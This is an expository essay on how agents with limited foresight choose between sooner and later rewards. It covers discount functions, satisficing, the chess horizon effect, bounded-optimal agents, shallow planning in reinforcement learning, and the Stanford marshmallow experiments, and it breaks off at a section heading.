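# How Finite Agents Choose Between Present and Future Rewards

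## Choosing between sooner and later rewards: the basic ideas

An intertemporal choice is a choice between options whose costs and benefits fall at different times. Saving for old age and ordering dessert are both examples. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a survey of the economics and psychology of such choices, dates the topic to 1834. That year, the Scottish economist John Rae asked why some nations grow richer than others and pointed to differences in how strongly their people wish to save.

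Suppose a woman has saved money for a weekend by the sea. She can go this month, or wait a month and get an extra night for the same money at low-season prices. Researchers call the early trip the smaller-sooner reward and the longer trip the larger-later reward, and a choice between two such rewards is the standard test of patience. Suppose the early trip would give her 100 units of enjoyment and the longer one 115. On size alone, she should wait. But the later trip is a month away and may fall through, and the theory treats the delay and the risk separately.

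### Expected utility and discounted utility

Expected utility deals with the risk. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the chooser. To find the expected utility of an act, she lists its possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

She then picks the act with the highest total. If there is a one in ten chance that the hotel will be full next month and she will get no trip, waiting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 115 + 0.1 × 0 = 103.5, which is still more than the 100 she gets by going now. If the chance is one in five, the expected utility of waiting drops to 92, and she should go now.

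For the delay, economists use the discounted-utility model, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937. It values a plan as the sum of the utilities of all its periods, each one shrunk according to how far off it is:

U = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1+ρ) + u(c₂)/(1+ρ)² + … + u(c_T)/(1+ρ)^T

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are what the person consumes in each period, u is the enjoyment she gets from it in that period, and ρ is her discount rate. If the woman discounts at one ninth a month (about 11%), the later trip is worth 115 ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 103.5 to her today, so she waits. At 20% a month, it is worth 95.8, so she leaves now. The adjustments for risk and discounting multiply, so a one-in-ten risk and a discount rate of one ninth together reduce the later trip's value to about 93. She then leaves now, although she would have waited with either one alone.

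*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure utility, not to build a theory of patience. He imagined a person spreading a sum of money over time and used discounting as a step in inferring the shape of her utility function from her path of spending. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility. Economists adopted the model anyway. Since no body of evidence supported it, Frederick and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound-interest formula.

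The drawback of that simplicity is that the model combines every motive for preferring the present, or for resisting it, into the single number ρ. The model also assumes that enjoyment in one period does not depend on any other period. Samuelson himself later objected that the wine he drank yesterday affects how much he wants wine today. By 2002 researchers had tested virtually all of the model's assumptions and found them false in at least some situations. These findings damage the model as a description of people, but they are much weaker evidence that people choose badly because, as Frederick and colleagues point out, those who depart from discounted utility often do not think they have made a mistake, even after reflecting on the principle involved.

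### Discount functions and preference reversal

A discount function gives the weight that an agent puts on a reward as a function of its delay. Three are common in the literature. Samuelson's exponential function gives a reward at delay D the weight δ^D, where δ = 1/(1+ρ) and ρ is the discount rate, so the reward loses the same proportion of its value with each period of delay. In a hyperbolic function, the discount rate falls with delay. The weight is typically 1/(1+kD), where a larger k means a steeper initial drop. The quasi-hyperbolic function puts full weight on the present and βδ^D on every later period. When β is below 1, it reduces the weight of every delayed reward by the same proportion, which economists call present bias.

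The parameters in the table are illustrative. With these values, all three functions fall to about a third after ten periods, so they differ only in shape.

| Delay (periods) | Exponential (δ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.2) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.6, δ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The exponential discounter takes 10% off a reward's value for each period of delay. The hyperbolic discounter takes off 17% for the first period but only about 6% for the eleventh. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter takes off 43% for the first period and 5% for each period after that. Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein (2007) report in *Intertemporal Choice* that most of the evidence against the exponential curve comes from rats and pigeons, and that experiments with people also give hyperbolic curves.

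The shape determines whether an agent will keep to her own plans. Suppose that in January the woman compares a short trip in November with the longer one in December. If she discounts hyperbolically, with k = 0.2 per month, the November trip is worth 100/3 = 33.3 to her and the December trip 115/3.2 = 35.9, so she plans on December. When November comes, the short trip is worth its full 100 and the longer one only 115/1.2 = 95.8, so she takes the short trip, even though neither trip has changed and she has learned nothing new. This switch from the larger-later to the smaller-sooner reward as both draw near is called a preference reversal. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter in the table reverses in the same way.

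An exponential discounter never reverses her preference as the rewards get closer, because each passing month multiplies both values by the same factor. With δ = 0.9, the December trip is ahead by 3.5% in both January and November. In Fievet's example, someone indifferent between 1,000 euros today and 1,100 in a year is also indifferent between 1,000 euros in five years and 1,100 in six. Samuelson noticed that his chooser would keep to her first plan, and the economist Robert Strotz later proved that the exponential is the only discount function depending solely on delay that guarantees this.

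Reversals can be expensive. *Motivation must be Momentary* (2006), by the psychiatrist George Ainslie, describes how a trader with exponential preferences could buy a good from a hyperbolic discounter whenever she undervalues it and sell it back to her when her estimate rises. In the example, the woman would pay a little in January to swap a November booking for a December one, and pay again in November to swap back.

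It is harder to establish how often people reverse for this reason. Berns and colleagues cite estimates that more than half of those who give up smoking relapse within a year. Some of them may have relapsed because they found out how unpleasant quitting is, and a change of mind based on new information is not a reversal in the strict sense. Berns and colleagues also acknowledge that the discount function may not be the main cause of such backsliding.

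### What the ideal chooser needs

The sums above are easy because the example supplies every input. To maximise expected discounted utility, a chooser would need to know all her options, including those nobody has mentioned. She would also need to know every consequence of each option, however distant, and its probability. Her utilities would have to stay the same while she deliberates and afterwards, and the computation would have to take no effort or time.

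To rank two trips, the agent only needs to know which one is better, but to add enjoyments across dates, she must also know by how much. Stretching the gaps between her utilities could change which plan has the higher total, even if it left the ranking of individual enjoyments the same. On Fievet's reading, Samuelson saw this as a mental ability that the set-up of his thought experiment forces on the agent, and he doubted that people have it in general.

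Computation is a problem even in simple financial cases. Frederick and colleagues consider an offer to give up $5,000 today for $10,000 in five years, which is equivalent to an annual return of nearly 15%. Under the model, a person must work out her best plan of consumption for all future periods if she accepts, then her best plan if she refuses, and compare the two. Just comparing the return with her own impatience can give a quite different answer. If she can borrow $5,000 at 6%, she will owe about $6,700 after five years and have $10,000 to pay it with, so she should accept however impatient she is. Frederick and colleagues find this way of evaluating offers compelling as a norm but suspect that it may be too difficult to do. Many people have no worked-out plan of future spending, and few would recompute one for every offer.

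Bounded rationality is choice by an agent with limited information, time and computation. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who made the idea central to the study of decisions, argued that such an agent needs a different procedure from the ideal chooser's, not just a rougher version of the same calculation. All real agents are bounded to some degree, so choosing the sooner reward may reflect what an agent was able to work out as well as what she wants.

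### Weak imagination and weak will

Long before the formula existed, the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued in *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1889) that people systematically underrate their future wants, for three reasons. First, we picture those wants incompletely, because we either can't do better or don't take the trouble, and a want that never comes to mind can't influence the choice. Second, our will is weak, as when a man spends his whole salary on the day he gets it, even though he knows what the rest of the month will be like. Third, life is short and uncertain, so a utility of 100 that we have an even chance of living to see is worth about 50 to us now.

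Böhm-Bawerk thought imagination and will mattered more than mortality. Mortality hardly affects ordinary choices, he thought, since a healthy middle-aged man would not value £100 due next year any less for fear of dying first. He was unsure how far imagination and will differ. Perhaps, he wrote, the man with the salary gives in because he knows of the future hardship but does not picture it vividly enough. In that case weak will is a kind of weak imagination. Böhm-Bawerk left the question to the psychologists because he thought it made no difference to his economics, but it matters to anyone who wants to help the man. If he cannot picture the end of the month, a clearer picture would help him, but if he can and spends anyway, he needs something that keeps the money out of his reach.

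Böhm-Bawerk also denied that the undervaluation grows evenly with time. He observed that when the will is at fault, people may value an immediate enjoyment much more than a delayed one, but a distant enjoyment little or no more than one even further off. This nearly describes the quasi-hyperbolic column in the table.

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the English economist Arthur Pigou attributed the preference for sooner rewards entirely to faulty perception: "our telescopic faculty is defective", so future pleasures look smaller than they are. In *The Theory of Interest*, the American economist Irving Fisher used a similar phrase, a "perspective underestimate" of the future, to describe Böhm-Bawerk's view.

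These writers relied on introspection and everyday observation. Later comparisons between species loosely fit their emphasis on imagination. According to a study that Berns and colleagues cite, cotton-top tamarin monkeys cannot wait more than about eight seconds to triple a food reward, while most people can care about outcomes decades away. Some researchers have suggested that this difference comes from the ability to form a mental image of a delayed outcome. But monkeys and people differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish that this ability is the cause.

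### Three reasons for taking the earlier reward

An agent may take the smaller-sooner reward because she gives the later one less weight just for being later. She makes no mistake about the facts, since she knows how good the later trip would be and is sure of getting it. Frederick and colleagues reserve the term "time preference" for this, and use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence. Philosophers still disagree about whether time preference is rational, and Callender (2022) takes up the dispute in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*

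She may instead doubt that she will get the later enjoyment. The hotel may close, the person who made the promise may break it, or she may fall ill. She then gives the later enjoyment full weight if it arrives and discounts it only for the chance that it won't, consistent with expected utility theory.

Or she may give the longer trip too little weight only because she can't picture it properly. She may imagine it vaguely, leave out half of what would make it good, or not have worked out what waiting would lead to.

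A single choice will not show which of these is at work. A discount rate of one ninth a month lowers the value of the later trip from 115 to 103.5. A one-in-ten chance of losing the trip has the same effect, and so does a mental picture that leaves out a tenth of the enjoyment. A longer series of choices may not help either, because a steady 10% risk of loss in each period produces the whole exponential column of the table in an agent with no time preference. Even preference reversals are ambiguous. *A Vague Theory of Choice over Time* (2004) presents a model in which future events look more blurred the further off they are, and this blurring alone can produce reversals. Other economists have since derived hyperbolic-looking discounting from noisy forecasts made by perfectly patient agents.

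In tests with money, people may prefer the earlier sum for reasons other than impatience. A student who expects a good salary has more use for £100 now than later because she is poorer now. Cash in hand is also a reserve against urgent needs. In Böhm-Bawerk's example, £100 will yield 1,000 units of utility in five years, but there is a one-in-ten chance that an urgent need will arise before then, and spending the money on that need would yield 1,200. Having the money now is therefore worth 1,000 + 0.1 × 200 = 1,020, so preferring it is not evidence of impatience. To avoid the problem in the student's case, Fisher looked for pure time preference only where consumption is equal in both periods.

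We can separate the explanations by changing something that should affect only one of them. If a credible guarantee of the later reward makes people wait, doubt about receiving it was part of the cause. If describing the same delay differently makes them more willing to wait, their impatience comes at least partly from how they see the delay. Berns and colleagues report several studies in which people discounted a later payment less when it was described by its calendar date than by a waiting time of the same length. A settled taste for earlier enjoyment should not depend on the wording. It is therefore unsafe to infer a discount rate directly from a choice, though the result does not show how much ordinary impatience comes from poor foresight.

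An agent with limited time, knowledge and computing power may take the earlier reward because she cares less about later rewards, doubts that the later one will come, or foresees it poorly. If poor foresight is a large part of the reason, can she work out distant consequences without her present wants influencing the result?

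## A chess player who cannot search every line of play

Chess separates limited foresight from most other reasons for taking an earlier reward. A win on move sixty counts as much as a win on move twenty, so the player has no time preference. The rules fix what every move does, so she need not doubt that a forced win will come. But she lacks the time to work out where her moves lead, so she may take a pawn now and miss a win ten moves later.

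### The size of the calculation

To choose by expected utility, the player would have to follow every line of play to its end and assign a probability to each of her opponent's possible replies. She could avoid the probabilities by assuming that her opponent always finds the strongest reply, but she would still have to follow every line. Suppose each player has 30 legal moves at every turn, where a turn is one move by one player. There are 30 lines after one turn, 900 after two, and 30¹⁰, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴, after ten. A machine that examined a million lines a second would need about 19 years to examine the lines for ten turns. Each additional turn takes 30 times as long, so eleven turns would take about 560 years, and many games last 80 turns or more.

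Chess programs do better than this because they can abandon a move as soon as they find a reply that refutes it. If the program tries the best moves first, this technique, alpha-beta pruning, cuts the ten-turn search to about 49 million lines, which takes less than a minute, but a twenty-turn search would still take about 37 years.

Much shorter decisions can also be too hard to compute. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers a person who must choose among a few actions after seeing one signal, such as an investor reading a company's accounts. The investor knows how companies produce accounts, but must work out how likely these accounts would be if the company were sound and if it were failing. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Liu proves that no efficient procedure always finds the action with the highest expected utility, unless one action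 is best whatever the truth is. This holds even with only two possible signals. The result applies to procedures that must handle every way of generating signals, however contrived, so ordinary investors may seldom meet the hard cases.

### Looking for a good move

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in any complex choice, and he proposed a simpler procedure. The player sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, divided by her aspiration level. She then plays the first move she finds whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Simon later named this satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then stopping.

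Suppose White is about to make her twentieth move. She has a rough idea of some positions, about ten moves on, that are clearly won for her, and she picks a move that could lead to one of them if Black makes the replies she hopes for. She then considers Black's other replies. Some lead to new positions that she recognises as won, and she adds these to her list. If a reply leads to a position that is not clearly won, she may drop the move and try another. She only has to notice when a won position has become a drawn one, or a drawn one lost, so she doesn't need a fine scale for comparing positions.

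Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each player would give about 10²⁴ legal variations, but he examined fewer than 100. This is a rough estimate, and the reduction depends on knowledge of chess. A beginner recognises few won positions, so she has to search much further before she can stop.

The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so the search normally ends. A more persistent agent first looks for options she has not considered, and lowers her standard only if that fails.

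One objection is that someone who would accept $15,000 for her house would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replies that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before she sees the next, so she has to decide the lowest offer she will accept. In an appendix, he shows that her best rule is to accept any offer above what she can expect to get by not selling that day. Suppose she receives one offer today and one tomorrow, each equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and a dealer will pay $14,000 on the third day. Tomorrow she should accept anything above $14,000, so if she waits until then she can expect to get (14,000 + 15,000 + 18,000) ÷ 3, or about $15,667. She should therefore refuse $15,000 today but accept it tomorrow.

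To work this out, the seller needs the probability of every offer on every remaining day. Simon's ordinary seller doesn't know these probabilities. She assumes there is some price at which she could certainly sell by a final date, starts with a high asking price, watches the offers, and adjusts her price until somebody meets it.

In *Rationality within Reason* (1992), the philosopher David Schmidtz treats satisficing and optimising as two rules for when to stop searching. An optimiser stops when the chance of finding something better, multiplied by the gain from finding it, is less than what she would give up by searching further. A satisficer stops when she has found something good enough. The two may stop at the same point, but they need different information to do so. Schmidtz concedes that it is hard to see why anyone choosing from a ranked list would take less than the best. But when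 someone has to search for the options, the search takes time from her other goals, and settling for a good enough house may make her life as a whole go better.

A satisficer can look impatient. Suppose the woman with the seaside savings will settle for any trip worth at least 90 units of enjoyment. She finds the early trip, sees that it is worth 100, and books it without considering the longer one. An observer who assumed that she had compared the two would infer a discount rate above 15% a month, although she may not discount at all.

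### Losses pushed past the horizon

A chess program that cannot search to the end of the game stops at a set depth and scores the positions it has reached. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, described the errors this causes and named them the horizon effect. His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), contains the classic example.

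ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example in which Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop, and observes that any human player sees at once that Black will capture it. A chess program playing White looks three turns ahead and then checks only captures. If it retreats the bishop, a black pawn advances and shuts the bishop in, and the score reflects the loss. But the program also tries pushing a pawn to attack a black knight. Black takes the pawn and White retreats the bishop, which uses up the three turns. Black now needs a quiet pawn move to trap the bishop, but the final check covers only captures, so the program scores the bishop as safe and gives up the pawn.

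On the next move the bishop still can't be saved, so the program looks for something else to give up. In Berliner's example it would probably trade a rook for Black's bishop, which scores better than losing its own bishop for nothing. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind. Someone who takes out a new loan each month to repay the last one, and looks only a month ahead, makes the same mistake.

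Such a program gives full weight to consequences within its planning depth, the number of steps ahead it works out, and no direct weight to anything later. It may abandon its plans when a distant loss comes within that depth. To an observer, this could look like a preference reversal, though the program's goal has stayed the same.

The cut-off can also make a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to promotion. Two bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, would let the pawn become a queen. But the queen would arrive after the three turns the program searches, so it pushes the pawn at once and makes Black give up a knight for it. A knight is a much smaller gain than a queen, so the program has taken the smaller-sooner reward, even though it has no discount rate.

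Searching deeper helps only up to a point. One early remedy was to extend the preferred line by two turns to check whether the threat was gone. Berliner pointed out that this exposes threats that take one move to carry out, but misses those that take two. Programmers also added extra depth after checks and quiescence search, which follows captures until the position settles. In 1992 the computer scientist Tony Marsland, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, still listed delaying moves that hide a loss as an unresolved defect. Greater depth and better scoring have since made such blunders rarer, but a program with enough delaying moves can still push a loss past any fixed depth.

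### Judging the position where the search stops

An evaluation function is a rule that scores a position without calculating further moves. Early chess programs used hand-written rules, which counted the pieces and added points for features such as control of the centre. Many current programs use a neural network trained on a very large number of positions. The network learns from the results of games or deeper searches which kinds of position tend to turn out well, and its score stands in for the moves the program has not calculated.

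Simon had suggested something similar for choices in general. At each step, he wrote, an agent could count both the immediate payoff and the position in which it leaves her, much as a household counts both consumption and savings. If she looks H steps ahead, she values a plan as

r₀ + δr₁ + … + δ^(H−1)r_(H−1) + δ^H v(s_H)

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards along the way, δ is the discount factor, s_H is the position where she stops, and v is her estimate of everything that follows. In chess, δ is 1 and every reward before the end of the game is zero, so the choice depends entirely on v unless the search reaches the end.

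With a good v, a short search may be enough. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that adds up the rewards over a few steps and uses a learned estimate for the rest. On a simulated control task, looking five steps ahead worked much better than looking one, but looking nine steps ahead eventually worked no better than five. A longer search won't necessarily correct for a biased v, because the same error enters the score of every line that ends in the kind of position v misjudges.

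Simon noted that discounting makes errors in the estimated later values less important, which gives agents a reason to discount even if they care no less about the future. If v is wrong by 10 units and the agent stops after ten steps, the error changes her total by 10 when δ is 1, but by only 3.5 when δ is 0.9. However, she also discounts real later gains.

Discounting also limits how much an agent can miss by stopping its search early. If no reward is larger than R and the discount factor is δ, everything after step H is worth at most δ^H R/(1−δ). *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards* (Bartlett, Gabillon and colleagues, 2019) uses this bound to design a planning method. With R = 1 and δ = 0.9, the whole future is worth at most 10, the part after ten steps at most 3.5, and the part after forty steps at most 0.15. A chess player cannot dismiss the distant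 future this way, because a loss on move sixty counts in full.

In some problems, though, an agent can stop looking ahead early and lose nothing, because nothing further in the future would change its present choice. *How long is long enough?* (2024), on scheduling energy storage, defines a forecast horizon as a planning horizon long enough that no later prices could change the best decision now. If a battery's operator will empty it at tomorrow evening's price peak whatever happens afterwards, next week's prices do not affect whether to charge it tonight. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) uses a related measure, the "effective planning horizon", beyond which more information about the future adds no profit.

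### A step back for a later gain

The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, contrasts two kinds of maximiser. Natural selection is his example of a locally maximising machine. In his simplified account, a mutation spreads if its first carrier leaves more descendants because of it. The population improves by small steps until every further step would make it worse, then stays there even if a quite different form would be better.

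Such a machine cannot wait, which for Elster means refusing an improvement in order to keep a better one available. Suppose form B of a protein is better than form A, and C is better than B. A can mutate into either, but B cannot mutate into C. If B appears first, it spreads, and the population can no longer reach C. The machine also cannot use an indirect strategy, which means accepting something worse to reach something better. If B is instead worse than A, and C can only arise from B, the population stays at A.

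Elster calls people globally maximising machines because they can both wait and use indirect strategies. His simplest example is investment, in which people consume less now to consume more later. He considers this ability normal in people and holds that failures to use it are what need explaining. The woman who turns down the early trip is waiting in his sense, while a chess player who gives up a piece for a later advantage is using an indirect strategy.

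Berliner describes a queen sacrifice that a former world champion played during an exhibition of twenty simultaneous games. White gives up the queen on the first move and checkmates on the tenth, which takes nineteen turns counting both players. The best programs of the time searched about five turns ahead, by which point White has won back only a pawn. Berliner believed that 99% of masters would find the combination. He thought the hard part was conceiving that such a solution might exist. Following it is fairly easy, since White gives check on most moves and Black has few replies.

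The example suggests that the difference between Elster's two machines is partly a matter of degree. A program that looks five turns ahead will give up a pawn if it finds a way to win the pawn back by the fifth turn, but it will not make a sacrifice whose benefit comes later than that. A person who cannot see far enough ahead has the same limit, whatever her general ability to invest.

She may still get further by starting from the goal. In one of Berliner's endgames, a program moves its king to the centre because its evaluation function favours central squares, and then has to choose the least bad way of leaving. A human player sees that the king could attack Black's weak pawns and looks for a path to them round the edge of the board. She plans the route without considering Black's moves, then checks it against them. The route takes the king away from the centre, but it wins easily.

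### Counting the cost of thinking

A defender of expected utility can reply that thinking uses up time and effort, so the player should include that loss in the utility she maximises. The statistician I. J. Good called this Type II rationality in 1971 and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Suppose the player has found a reasonable move and thinks there is a one in five chance that ten more minutes would turn up a move worth 10 units more. Those ten minutes of thought are then worth 2 units. If ten minutes on her clock are worth 3 units, she should move now.

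This explains why it can be rational to stop before finding the best move. But to apply it, the player needs to know the one in five and the 10. She could spend a minute estimating them, but deciding whether the estimate is worth a minute also takes time. Schmidtz gives the example of comparing toothpaste brands, where finding out exactly when to stop may take information that is not worth collecting for such aLpurchase.

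In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian add that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem. They accept that chess programs do well with rough rules for limiting the search. But if the player has to justify each decision separately, Type II rationality gives her no reason to follow a rough rule when a better sequence of thoughts is available.

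Their solution is to evaluate the program that produces the decisions. A perfectly rational agent would always choose the act with the highest expected utility, and no program may be able to do this. A program that eventually finds that act is possible in principle, but in chess it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian instead define a bounded-optimal agent as one whose program does as well as any program could on its machine and in its environment. In symbols, the best program is

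l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

where M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, E is the environment, and V is the value of running program l there. Since L_M is finite, at least one program must be best.

Suppose two chess programs each have two hours to make forty moves. One spends three minutes on every move. The other moves almost instantly when only one reply makes sense and saves its time for difficult positions. If the second wins more games, it is the better program, even though it will occasionally move too fast and lose. Because we are judging the program by its results over many games, it does not have to prove at each move that it has thought for the right length of time, so the regress does not arise. Moral philosophers make a similar change when they assess general rules instead of single acts.

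Somebody still has to find the best program, so the regress has moved from the agent to the designer, or to training or evolution. There may be more time for the search at that stage, and its result may serve a great many decisions. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, using automated mail sorting as an example. They also define a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine. The definition is less helpful to a person in the middle of a game, since she cannot check whether her habits of thought are the best available to her. Habits that worked against past opponents may also fail against new ones.

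Russell and Subramanian say that Simon's work on satisficing described many real agents but gave no general account of how a limited agent ought to be built. Under their definition of bounded optimality, satisficing is right wherever the best program for the machine and the environment satisfices. By the same test, an agent who often takes the smaller-sooner reward could be bounded-optimal, if evaluating the later one usually loses the agent more than it gains.

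### When a shorter horizon gives better play

So far, looking further ahead has taken the player more time but has not made her estimates less reliable, because she knows the rules. Outside games, agents have to learn from experience what their actions lead to. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent with an inaccurate model can do better by planning less far ahead, even when its goal is long-term reward.

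Jiang and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the act chosen. The discount factor used in planning sets the horizon. A factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, and 0.9 gives about ten. With a longer horizon, more policies (rules for what to do in each state) could turn out to be best, which raises the risk that the chosen policy looks good only because of errors in the model. Statisticians call this overfitting, and Jiang and colleagues derive limits on the resulting loss from measures of the number and flexibility of the candidate policies.

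Suppose, for example, that act A is better than act B by 3 units in the near future, which the agent can judge exactly. In the distant future, B is better by 1 unit, but she misjudges that difference by 6 units, with an equal chance of erring in either direction. If she ignores the distant future, she correctly chooses A, which is 2 units better overall. If she includes it, she will estimate either that A is ahead by 8 or that B is ahead by 4, so she will choose wrongly half the time.

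If B's distant advantage is 5 units instead, B is better overall by 2. Ignoring the distant future is now wrong every time, while including it is wrong only half the time. If her model were off by only 1 unit, looking far ahead would give the right answer in both cases. So a short horizon is an advantage when the errors are large compared with the distant stakes, but not in general.

Later research has examined when the trade-off favours a short horizon. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016), Jiang, Singh and Tewari consider agents that have accurate models and shorten their horizon to save computation. They identify features of the rewards, and of how states follow one another, that limit how much an agent can lose by doing so. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), Lefebvre and Durand find that a shorter horizon may be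 especially useful when the agent cannot observe the whole state of its environment, as most people making long-term plans cannot.

An agent can vary how far ahead it plans depending on the situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) presents a method that learns how much a model's errors build up around each state, and plans further ahead where the model is more reliable. Agents trained this way learned more efficiently than those trained with the comparison methods. Similarly, a chess player might calculate a forced sequence deeply but look only a few moves ahead in an open position.

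In *HaM-World* (2026), a system that learns a model of its surroundings performed best on each of four control tasks with a planning horizon between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, it performed 8.8% to 85.8% worse on three of the tasks than at its usual horizon of 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The system observes its real surroundings and plans again after every step, so it never has to rely on a forecast all the way to the end. Bartlett and colleagues likewise require only a good first action, because the agent can plan the next one after taking it.

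The kind of accuracy a model has also matters. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned model on a navigation task. The version that best predicted the next step was the worst of the three at reaching distant goals. Its sharper predictions may have led the planner to commit to extreme actions. But the versions also differed in how much past information they used, and three versions on one task are too few to tell which explanation is right.

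If each step of a forecast has a 90% chance of being right, and one mistake ruins everything after it, a ten-step forecast is right only about 35% of the time. An agent who weighted distant rewards by these chances would look like an exponential discounter, as would an agent who faced a steady risk of loss.

### How far ahead people look

Researchers long disagreed about whether experts look further ahead than novices, partly because planning depth is hard to measure in a game as complex as chess. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues used a simpler game in *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (2023). Players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The researchers fitted players' choices with a model that explores promising lines first, scores positions by simple features, and sometimes overlooks a feature. Stronger players planned more deeply in laboratory and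 mobile-app data. They also overlooked fewer features and remembered positions better, so greater depth is only part of what makes them strong.

The same person may also plan further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people planned less far ahead under time pressure and adjusted their depth to the demands of the task. In another cited experiment, people tended to stop exploring a line of action once it involved a large loss. This habit saves effort, but a chess player who relied on it would miss a good queen sacrifice, and an investor might miss any good investment that starts with a large loss.

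Kim and colleagues build this variation into a model of people crossing a simulated road and overtaking on a simulated highway. The model learns one set of goals from everyone's behaviour, along with several policies that plan different numbers of steps ahead. A further component estimates how much weight to give each policy in the current situation. On episodes kept out of the training data, the model correctly predicted 64.7% of the 52 pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for a standard model that assumes unlimited foresight. For the 47 drivers, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Measures based on the estimated planning depth also correlated with self-reported anxiety in the road-crossing task and self-reported motor impulsivity in the highway task.

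The estimated depth still depends on the model. Kim and colleagues chose the range of depths in advance, from 2 to 10 steps for the pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for the drivers, and the model uses a learned estimate for later steps. They also point out that many combinations of goals and planning can produce the same behaviour. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car may care little about the danger, or may care a lot but not have looked far enough ahead to see it.

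## Children waiting for a second marshmallow

A four-year-old choosing between one marshmallow now and two later hardly needs to look ahead. She knows which option she prefers and can usually repeat the rule. If she ends up with only one marshmallow, the limited planning depth that constrains chess players is probably not the reason. Many children also choose to wait and then give up partway, so an explanation has to cover why they stop waiting as well as what they want.

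### The bell and the cake tin

The best-known experiments took place at a nursery school at Stanford University. *Cognitive and Attentional Mechanisms in Delay of Gratification* (Mischel, Ebbesen and Zeiss, 1972) describes tests on children aged from about three and a half to five and a half. An adult showed the child a marshmallow and a pretzel stick, asked which she would rather eat, and said he had to leave the room. She could have the one she had chosen if she waited until he came back, or she could ring a bell to bring him back at once and get only the other one. He did not say how long he would be away, and returned after 15 minutes if she had not rung. Later versions offered one marshmallow now or two later, which gave the test its popular name.

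In an earlier experiment, Mischel and Ebbesen found that seeing the reward made it harder for children to wait. They had expected it to help, since a child who could see the reward might imagine how good it would taste. The 1972 experiments therefore varied what the children could see and what they thought about.

| Rewards | What the adult suggested | Children | Mean wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
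| In view | Nothing | 10 | under 0.5 |
| In view | Playing with a toy spring | 10 | 8.6 |
| In view | Thinking of fun things | 10 | 12.1 |
| Under a cake tin | Nothing | 4 | 12.9 |
| Under a cake tin | Thinking of fun things | 4 | 14.5 |
| Under a cake tin | Thinking about the rewards | 8 | 0.8 |

The toy and the pleasant thoughts alone were not enough to keep children in the room. Twenty other children had the same toy or suggestion but no reward to wait for, and none of them stayed for 15 minutes. In a second experiment, with 26 children and the rewards in view, the kind of thought also mattered. Children who thought of fun things waited 13.3 minutes on average, while those who thought of sad things gave up about as early as those who thought about the food.

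Mischel and colleagues concluded that waiting is frustrating and that focusing on the reward makes it more frustrating. The children seemed to know this. Some sang to themselves or hid their heads in their arms, and one girl fell asleep.

These results fit poorly with Böhm-Bawerk's suggestion that people give in because they picture the future too faintly. The children who thought about the hidden food presumably pictured it most clearly, and none of the eight waited more than two minutes. But picturing a marshmallow vividly mostly means picturing eating one, and the child could eat something sweet straight away by ringing the bell. She need not also think about being better off in ten minutes. Later experiments in the same programme found that children waited longer if they thought of the rewards abstractly, so what they pictured may matter more than how clearly they pictured it.

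The groups were very small, and larger groups showed a smaller effect. Among 52 Stanford children from several experiments who could see the rewards and were given no advice, the average wait was about six minutes, compared with about ten for 58 who could not see them. That difference is still clear, but much smaller than the one between half a minute and thirteen minutes. By age six, hiding the rewards no longer made a difference.

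### Waiting at four and exam results at eighteen

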